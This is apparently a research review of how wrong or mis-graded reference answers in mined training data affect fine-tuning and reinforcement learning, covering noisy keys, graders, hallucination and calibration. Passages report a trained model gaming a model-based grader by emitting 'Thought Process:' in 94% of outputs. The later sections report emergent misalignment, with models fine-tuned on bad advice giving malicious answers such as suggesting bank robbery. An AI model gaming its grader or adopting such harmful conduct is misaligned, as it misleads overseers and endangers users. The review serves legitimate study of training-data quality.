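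| Stored key | Five right attempts | Three wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.87 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 1.22 (the shared error) | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 5.04 (matches no attempt) | 0 | 0 |

If the key contains the same misreading, training discourages the correct solutions and encourages the wrong ones. If no attempt matches the key, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A rare match has a large effect. If one of the eight attempts matched a wrong key, its advantage would be +2.65, and the other seven would get −0.38 each.

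Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. They define "can't" as a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the wrong answer turns up among the model's attempts. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has about a 34% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.95⁸). SFT doesn't depend on what the model produces, because it trains the model on every stored answer, including those it would never have written.

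### Gains from wrong answers

An influential experiment suggested that correct reference answers hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems where its most common answer was wrong, and rewarded it for giving that answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with correct reference answers. Even random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

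The model was probably not learning mathematics from wrong answers. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. After training on wrong or random rewards, about 90% or more of its responses contained code. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every response with a sentence about using Python, and its accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to such reported gains in general, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

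Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong reference answers might help. First, many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the rewarded attempts contain mostly correct reasoning. Second, an attempt can match the reference answer only if it states its own answer in a form the grader can find, so training rewards good formatting even when the reference answer is wrong.

The model may also have seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with several kinds of faulty reward, including the model's own wrong majority answers. Gupta and Joshi summarise its results in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a new test that the Qwen model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards brought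 stable gains.

In the original experiment, correct keys had a clear advantage over wrong ones on AIME 2025, which is more recent than the model's training data. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from wrong keys or got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that faulty rewards helped a Llama model, but on only two of its tasks, so the effect seems to depend on the match between model and task. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that even random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability.

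### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers from this experiment and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset recorded only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the correct answer in a different form.

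To clean the whole set, they had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, then removed every supposedly wrong answer that a checking program or a GPT-5 judge matched to one of them. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. That share is below 22%, the lower end of the Wilson interval for 8 out of 20, so some right answers may have survived the cleaning. If so, the results below slightly understate the harm from wrong reference answers.

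When trained on the remaining wrong reference answers instead of correct ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang mixed right and wrong reference answers, the average drop in score grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. None of five variants of the algorithm, including one designed to correct for noise and given the true noise rate, made up the drop at 50%.

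The model could easily match the wrong reference answers because they were its own frequent mistakes. On average, they gave it 149% more reward than correct ones did, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The trained model still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem. But with several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points, which suggests it had lost some ways of reaching right answers.

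Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, but their results support a weaker claim. Cleaning the data widened the MATH-500 gap between models trained on correct keys and those trained on wrong keys from about 5 points to 9. In both papers, the model trained on wrong keys still outscored the untrained model on single attempts. The two papers therefore disagree more about how much better correct keys would have been than about whether wrong keys can raise a score.

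One of their results doesn't fit the simple account of inactive keys. When they replaced every key with a random number, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, although few attempts should have matched a key. This may be because the rare matches were the only signal. They used 16 attempts per question, which gives a single match an advantage of +3.87, so lucky guesses would have had a strong influence with no correct keys to counteract them.

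#### Errors made by people

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes by human annotators, using BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should retrieve the answer. The model earns a reward if its query returns the same result as the dataset's query. One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 items and another checked the corrections. They found errors in 372 of them, or 62%.

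The researchers trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected items. On a test set that other people had corrected, the models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. This is better evidence about mined data than the mathematics experiment, because the errors occurred naturally and didn't come from the model being trained. But the noise rate was higher than GPT-4o's estimate of 44% for WebInstruct, and a faulty query is a different kind of mistake from a wrong letter in a quiz key.

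### Random grading errors and fixed wrong keys

In other experiments, reinforcement learning tolerated a good deal of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks and sometimes reversed the test results for every attempt in a group. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within a point of the score with error-free grading, although the 95% interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

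For a set of right and wrong attempts, reversing all the rewards reverses the sign of every advantage. In the distance problem, it would give the right attempts −0.77 and the wrong ones +1.29, exactly as the matching wrong key did. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, the signal has 60% of its full strength but still points in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the model saw a question, so the correct signal would usually outweigh them over time. In a mined dataset, a wrong reference answer is wrong every time, so the model can recover only through what it learns from other questions.

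Gupta and Joshi use this difference to reconcile the findings. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong answer keys that follow the model's own errors gradually lower its accuracy. Among random errors in the programming experiment, reversing rewards for individual attempts did more harm than reversing them for whole groups, with 10% noise lowering the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86.

### Which models can tolerate wrong keys?

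In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They replaced some of the correct reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the reference answers wrong, most results stayed close to those obtained with correct answers. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% wrong. The Llama models on those subjects, and the Qwen model on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse once half the reference answers were wrong.

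This may not contradict Zhu and Kang's finding that even small amounts of noise reduce accuracy. A loss of 1.5 points could still count as staying close, and a model can improve on its starting score while falling well short of what it would have achieved with correct keys. Rahman and colleagues also kept only questions that the model had solved in at least one of 16 attempts but not in all 16, so it was already able to find the right answer to every question.

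They attribute the differences to pretraining and to how well a model's reasoning supports its answers. On mathematics, the Llama model quickly learned to give the reference answers, right or wrong, often with reasoning that didn't justify them. After further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and SFT on worked reasoning, a small Llama model improved even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong. SFT on final solutions alone was much less effective. Rationales can therefore matter even for RLVR, when the model is trained on them beforehand.

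Yang and colleagues tested active and inactive keys separately, training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions. For inactive keys, they used text that the model was unlikely to write. For active keys, they replaced the right answer during training with a wrong one from the model's current attempts. The table below shows average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the model averaged 24.8 before this training. The last two columns show results with a method for correcting keys during training.

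| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Active | Inactive, corrected | Active, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 44.9 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 44.9 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 37.4 | 25.1 |

Active keys did more harm at every noise level, but between 30% and 70% the difference was under two points. At 90%, the model trained with inactive keys was still far better than before training, while the one trained with active keys was worse. The scores vary irregularly (with correction, 50% active noise gave a better result than 30%), so small differences mean little. The active keys were also an unusually severe test because each one came from an attempt the model had just made, whereas a fixed wrong key in a mined dataset would sometimes match no attempt.

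### When majority correction entrenches an error

The correction method in the table replaces suspect reference answers with the model's most common answer. Yang and colleagues record the most common answer to each question in every pass through the data, and the share of attempts that gave it. After an initial period, they replace the reference answer if that share has been rising quickly enough and the current most common answer has also ranked first in more passes than any other.

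This can work because learning carries over between questions. Early in training, the model's accuracy improved about as fast on questions with wrong reference answers as on those with correct ones. With 50% active noise, more than 90% of the majority answers the method selected were correct.

The mathematical argument for this pattern assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong key. If the wrong answer is already more likely, correction can leave a wrong key in place or even replace a right one. For example, if the key to the economics exercise wrongly says that aggregate demand falls when a country goes to war, and the model says the same in most of its attempts, training makes that answer more common, so the wrong key passes both tests and stays. If the key is right but related questions have wrong keys, training on those questions could spread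 the same misconception until the method replaces the right key.

Majority answers are often wrong on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong for 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. When Rahman and colleagues used majority answers as the sole source of rewards, only models specialised in mathematics improved reliably. A general Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on giving the same output, which maximised agreement.

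Majority correction may be more useful for damaged questions. In the remainder exercise that lost its exponent, the stored answer is still 2, but a competent model will nearly always answer 0. Changing the stored answer to 0 makes it consistent with the damaged question, although the pair no longer matches the exercise on the web page.

### Right answers that the grader rejects

A correct key can have the same effect as a wrong one if the grader doesn't recognise equivalent answers. In their work on *General-Reasoner*, Ma and colleagues give three examples in which a rule-based grader rejected a correct answer:

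| Task | Stored answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equation of a line perpendicular to a surface | x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t |
| Partial pressures in a mixture of two alcohols | 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | a sentence giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol |
| Work done in pushing a box | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m |

The rejected answers differ from the reference answers only in notation, rounding or the name of the unit (a joule is a newton-metre). In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, the rule-based grader accepted only 22.2%. A small model trained as a grader accepted 78.7%, but it had been trained on Gemini's verdicts, which made agreement more likely. Lists and free text caused the most trouble, but even multiple-choice answers could fail if the model wrote out an option instead of giving its letter.

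Rejections like these can teach a model to imitate the key's format. For example, all eight attempts at the distance problem might be right, with five giving 61√(2/905) and three giving 2.87. A strict grader whose key is the exact form will reject the decimal answers, which then get an advantage of −1.29. If all eight attempts give 2.87, the grader rejects them all and the model learns nothing from the question.

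The effect on the final model seems moderate. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 steps with a rule-based grader and, separately, for 120 steps with a model-based grader. The model scored 58.1% on MMLU-Pro with the rule-based grader and 60.1% with the model-based one. On their mathematics tests, the model-based grader improved the score by only 0.4 points. MMLU-Pro scores stopped improving after about 60 steps with the rule-based grader but kept rising with the model-based one.

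*TinyV* (2025) reports faster learning and better final results in mathematics after adding a small model to recognise correct answers that rule-based graders had rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points. They also report that rule-based graders recognise 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science, so the rejection of correct answers is likely to be a worse problem for WebInstruct's science questions than for its mathematics questions.

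A different risk of using a model as the grader is that the trained model may learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. Mistakes that the trained model can reliably trigger are much more dangerous than random ones. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader tended to reward.

### Which defects of mined data matter here?

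The only direct evidence from WebInstruct shows that mined answers can be good enough for RLVR after heavy filtering. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 230,000 questions that they had traced to their source pages and filtered with Gemini models. This raised its score from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro and from 60.2% to 76.0% on MATH-500. But they didn't train a model on unfiltered answers or estimate how many wrong ones remained after filtering, so the harm caused by each kind of defect has to be inferred from how RLVR works and from experiments on other data.

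Wrong answer keys for multiple-choice questions are probably among the most damaging errors. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 90% chance of picking the wrong letter in the key, and being rewarded for it, at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸). A model is also likely to match wrong answers to yes-or-no questions and errors that reflect a common misconception, such as the direction of the shift in the economics exercise.

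A wrong reference answer taken from a neighbouring exercise is less likely to mislead the model if it is a long expression or an unusual number, because the model will hardly ever produce it. Most reference answers that became wrong because the question lost an exponent should also go unmatched, though small whole numbers will sometimes match by chance. Pairs whose wrong answer the model almost never produces mainly waste computation.

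Questions with missing information may do harm even when the reference answer is correct. If an exercise asks for the area of a shaded region but its figure is missing, the model can match the reference answer only by guessing the dimensions. Training would then reward the guess and discourage a response that pointed out the missing figure.

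## Can wrong training answers make a model less truthful or less safe?

Wrong training answers can make a model less truthful, and so can correct ones if they state facts the model hadn't already learned. In some experiments, models trained on wrong answers also recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. The training answers in those experiments were deliberately wrong, and the closest test with naturally occurring mistakes found almost no such effect. Accuracy scores can miss both problems because they don't measure what a model does when it lacks an answer or how it behaves on unrelated topics.

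### Learning to answer without knowing

Even an entirely true response could teach a model to make things up. Suppose a training question is about which minerals occur at a certain mine, and the response lists three that the base model has never linked to the place. SFT raises the probability of those names. The model can memorise them, or it can learn to produce plausible mineral names whenever someone asks this kind of question, a habit that would carry over to every other mine.

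A refiner could cause this whenever it adds a fact, because the refiner is often larger than the model being trained. Qwen-72B, one of WebInstruct's refiners, can probably answer many factual questions that Mistral-7B can't.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even when they sampled 16 answers per set. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a fine-tuning set of fixed size.

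The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of them, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had got worse. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the number of known facts the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the training facts are known, a model that has learned only those should score about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well should lower this to 36.4%. The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. On test questions that the base model had reliably answered, it scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through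 the training data.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranging the data so that the answers to unfamiliar questions, those beyond the model's knowledge, were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model drifted towards an even split between B and C. If a model can't work out an answer, it can still lower its training loss by guessing in the same proportions as the training answers.

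The team also replaced the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often, instead of guessing, as test questions became less familiar. Attaching the same number of "I don't know" replies to random questions did not have this effect.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The model guessed when the penalty for admitting ignorance was the same as for a wrong answer, but increasingly declined to answer when admitting ignorance carried no penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives no reward for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance, so guessing can only increase the model's reward, even if every reference answer is correct.

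### Guessing or forgetting?

Later work confirmed that training on unknown facts does harm but revised the explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. This drop did not occur when the model was trained on known facts alone.

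To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about made-up places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. Both kinds should have done equal harm if the model were only learning to assert things without knowing them. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may also say that Milan is in Greece.

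*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related result, that newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

 This fits the interference account, since a new answer can spread to questions that have nothing to do with it.

The two explanations cover different failures. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions the model could never answer. A model could therefore forget old facts through interference and also learn to guess at unfamiliar ones.

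Accuracy on known facts fell less with ordinary instruction data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below its starting point. Penalising the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier copy limited the drop from the peak to 1.7 points.

The original WebInstruct models were trained for only two passes over the data, and each question appears in about two versions. A false claim that occurs in a single question-answer pair may therefore be repeated too rarely to displace much of what a model already knows. A habit of guessing might form sooner, because it doesn't require memorising any particular fact.

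### Removing unknown facts from real instruction data

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that unfamiliar knowledge in instruction data makes models more informative but less truthful. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this by editing instruction data. They used 3,468 pairs that volunteers had written for a general-purpose assistant, and split each response into single claims. They asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, five differently worded questions about each claim that required knowledge. If the base model couldn't recall the claim consistently, a larger model rewrote the response without it. About a fifth of the claims that required knowledge failed this test.

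In their most controlled experiment, they kept the questions and the number of refusals in the training data the same and varied only how many of the remaining knowledge claims the base model knew. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The unsupported claims below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
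|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but the model also refused 43% of the requests and gave fewer correct facts. Training with 50% unknown claims gave almost the same results as training with 0%, so the harm did not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims.

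Kang and colleagues' account may explain the refusals. Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals, presumably to questions largely unfamiliar to the base model. In the first set, refusal was the only response to unfamiliar material. The other two also contained confident answers full of unfamiliar material, which made unfamiliarity a weaker signal to refuse.

This is the strongest evidence that a refiner's true additions could do harm, because the data were real instructions. But biographies of lesser-known people depend almost entirely on recall, while most of WebInstruct is mathematics and science, where a refiner adds algebra steps more often than obscure facts. The risk is probably greatest in pairs like the one about classifying minerals.

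### Confidence after training on wrong answers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. SFT trains a model to match the mixture of right and wrong answers in its data, so scattered errors should make it underconfident by lowering the probability it gives to right answers, even where it still ranks them first. Errors that agree with one another should instead make it confident in something false.

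Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the effect of wrong labels on a small classifier that reads a message and picks an option, such as the department that should handle it. They replaced some of the labels in its 2,818 training examples with random wrong ones.

| Random wrong labels | Change in accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
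| 0% | – | +6.6 points |
| 10% | −0.2 points | −4.6 points |
| 20% | −3.4 points | −12.3 points |
| 40% | −8.7 points | −24.3 points |

With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy hardly changed, but the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident. The size of the shift is uncertain, because Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once and adjusted the classifier's confidence after training using labels that included errors. Wrong labels that matched the classifier's usual mistakes also made it underconfident, and at 20% they reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random ones.

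Instruction tuning tends to make models that write text overconfident, even when nobody adds errors to the data. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that calibration got significantly worse after instruction tuning in a range of open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports growing overconfidence in every language tested. Earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) names instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of poor calibration.

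Label smoothing, which Huang, Lu and Zeng propose as a remedy, trains a model to give a little probability to answers other than the labelled one. Random wrong labels have much the same effect on average, which may be why they reduced the classifier's confidence. Mined pairs contain both scattered and consistent errors, and refining them sometimes removes words such as "likely", so the net effect on a model's confidence is hard to predict.

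### Bad advice and harmful conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, showed that training on wrong advice can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They then gave every copy 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.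 One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, although the grader was designed to reward bad advice.

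The OpenAI team traced the change to patterns of internal activity that represent kinds of character. One of these patterns was active when GPT-4o processed quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The team argues that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that bad advice is easier to predict as the speech of a malicious or sarcastic character. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens that character, so the model also adopts the character's other behaviour.

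The effect was easy to reverse in at least one case. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code almost eliminated its misalignment within 35 updates of four examples each. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

### How much of the data has to be bad?

When the OpenAI team mixed good and bad answers in the training data, models became mildly misaligned once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. The "malicious character" pattern became more active with as little as 5% bad data, a level at which the models gave no misaligned answers.

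Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with code, finance, health and legal questions, but they report the results inconsistently. According to the abstract, training on data that is 10–25% wrong badly damages performance in the field but not moral alignment. In the results section they call both effects insignificant, and in the discussion they claim that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose tenfold. The original GPT-4o gave no dangerous answers in three of the four fields and one in the fourth, so a tenfold rise would mean little. By their description, the graphs show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the data is wrong, and none for code.

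The study also had no model fine-tuned entirely on correct answers. The data point labelled 100% correct is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so some of the difference between it and the other models may come from fine-tuning itself. The study is therefore weak evidence that 10% or 25% wrong data makes a model unsafe.

Some bad examples also contribute more to misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model's weights with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each condition. Removing a random fifth made hardly any difference. Removing the most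 influential fifth lowered misalignment to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. But all 295 examples contained bad advice and the model was trained on nothing else, so this doesn't mean that a dataset with 5% bad advice would have the same effect. The most influential examples differed between models, so a list of dangerous pairs drawn up with one model may not suit another.

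### Mistakes that the model can recognise

Wrong answers can cause misalignment even when they contain nothing harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then revise each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately.

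In one sample problem, the correct answer is 108. A mildly wrong solution has the right setup but gives 120 × 0.9 as 110, while a very wrong one gets most of the problem's numbers wrong and ends with 240. In trivia, a mildly wrong answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and a very wrong one is that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

When the training answers were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the base model had found the training answers less probable. After training, the model wrote wrong answers to new questions but still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict between what a model states and what it represents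 as true causes the misalignment.

They tested the idea by teaching the model one false fact at a time, in two ways. Some training answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. Others came from a model that had been given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. For 11 of 12 facts, training on the story-based answers caused less misalignment, and the trained model usually came to represent the false fact as true. However, a simple word-counting program could tell the two sets of answers apart, so differences in style may have contributed to the result. Ordinary content filters flagged at most 2.2% of either set.

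### Do mined pairs carry the same risk?

The experiments with WebInstruct measured reasoning and chat, so the closest evidence on harmful conduct comes from an appendix to the OpenAI study. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes people had made naturally, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions. They also used 1,876 general question-and-answer pairs that were broken or unsuitable, such as those that referred to a graph the model couldn't see. These flaws are much like those in mined data.

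Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models also wrote garbled text, and training on good human data had a similar effect. Once the team excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The pattern linked to malicious characters was also not very active. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell, which suggests that refinement might reduce this problem.

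This is reassuring but not conclusive. The garbling began after 5 to 10 updates, so the models that passed the test may have seen little of the data. Fine-tuning on human data also made a version of GPT-4o without safety training behave worse while it was still coherent, mostly in areas where it had already been slightly misaligned.

GPT-4o estimated that 44% of WebInstruct's answers are wrong, which is above the 25% at which bad health advice had an effect, so the share of wrong answers alone can't rule out a risk. The kind of error matters more. Honest people make arithmetic slips, so training on such errors does little to push a model toward a malicious character. In *Knowingly Wrong*, answers with mild slips caused only 4% misalignment, even though every training answer was wrong. Most of WebInstruct's errors are probably of this sort.

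Some mined errors are much more obvious. In the remainder exercise that lost its exponent, a competent model will rate the stored answer as almost certainly wrong. If training on answers that a model rates as wrong causes misalignment, such pairs should be more dangerous for strong models, which detect more of the mistakes. However, these pairs are still scattered among correct answers, and nobody wrote them to deceive.

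A refiner's false explanation may make a wrong answer less harmful to a model's safety but more harmful to its truthfulness. The justification for calling "gypped" unbiased makes the answer key look reasonable, much as a coherent story made the false facts seem plausible. A model trained on it might be less likely to become misaligned but more likely to learn the claim as fact and repeat it.

Later training on good data would probably remove mild misalignment, as it did for the model trained on insecure code. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which, after the bad data was diluted or followed by training on harmless data, misalignment no longer showed up in general tests but persisted on prompts that resembled the original training data. For a model trained on WebInstruct, those prompts would look like exam questions, which safety tests rarely use.

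## Which checks and repairs work, and what do they cost?

The largest gains on WebInstruct have come from having a stronger model answer the questions again or criticise the stored answers. This requires at least one model response per pair, and it fails where the stronger model makes the same mistake as the web page. Filters are simpler, but in controlled comparisons they have changed scores by only a few points and have not always raised them. Copying text instead of rewriting it prevents most fabricated content but keeps errors from the source.

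### Going back to the page

When Ma and colleagues turned WebInstruct into a reinforcement learning dataset, they returned to the original web pages and collected the pairs again. This is the only repair here that can recover what conversion or extraction lost. For example, where 2 to the power 10 became "210", a better converter could restore the exponent.

Going back to the source page doesn't correct errors that were already on it. Ma and colleagues kept only questions with a human-written answer, which they describe as a way to ensure that people had verified the entries. But a person who posts an answer may be wrong, as the writer of the economics exercise probably was.

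Gemini 1.5 Pro filtered the new crawl's roughly 5 million entries down to about 1 million questions with short answers that a grader could check. Gemini 2.0 Flash then labelled each question by subject and difficulty, and the team dropped mathematics below university level. Requiring short, checkable answers suits reinforcement learning, but it discards proofs and open-ended explanations even when they are correct.

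People can find source errors by working out the answers themselves. Zhu and Kang did this for 600 database questions, with one of them correcting the questions and the other checking the corrections. Training on the corrected items raised scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points, one of the larger effects of any repair. But if two people each spent five minutes on every pair, treating WebInstruct's 10 million pairs the same way would take about 1.7 million hours of work.

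### Filtering by repeated attempts

For the last check, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write eight solutions to each remaining question. They dropped a question if none of the eight matched the stored answer, which suggested that the question was garbled or incomplete, or if all eight matched, which suggested that it was too easy. About 230,000 questions remained, less than 5% of the original entries.

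If each attempt independently matches the stored answer with probability p, a question survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

| Chance that one attempt matches | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

The filter depends only on p. A valid but very hard problem might have a p of 5%, and so might an easy problem whose wrong answer key matches an occasional slip. The filter keeps about 34% of both kinds, so it loses about two-thirds of these valid problems.

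The filter works well on wrong keys that Gemini almost never matches, such as a long expression from a neighbouring exercise. But those keys do the least harm in reinforcement learning. If the economics exercise has a wrong key and Gemini gives the same wrong answer half the time, the filter keeps the question 99% of the time. The filter is weakest against the most harmful keys, unless the model being trained makes different mistakes from Gemini's.

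Easy questions may teach a model little, but removing them also raises the share of errors in what remains, because their answers are the most certain. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and that attempts match 150 of these keys 1% of the time and the other 50 half the time. Of the 800 correct keys, attempts match 400 99% of the time and the other 400 half the time. Dropping only the questions that every attempt fails would lower the share of wrong keys from 20% to about 7%. Also dropping the questions that every attempt solves would raise it again, to about 12.5%.

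Ma and colleagues tested the effects of subject variety and of the grader, but not of this filter. The closest evidence comes from *DeepVision-103K* (2026), a set of mathematics questions with images. A filter based on success rates left 99,000 questions. Gemini 3.0 Flash then checked these for garbled text, images that didn't match their questions, and answers that differed from its own. This second check removed 22,000 questions, more than a fifth of those that had passed the first filter, although Gemini may have been wrong about some of them.

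The second check seems to have been worthwhile. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the model trained on checked data averaged 70.1% on mathematics tests, against 67.9% for the model trained on unchecked data. On general tests, they scored 70.9% and 69.6%. The model trained on unchecked data still did better than the base model. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of broken questions and wrong answers, so it can't show which did more harm.

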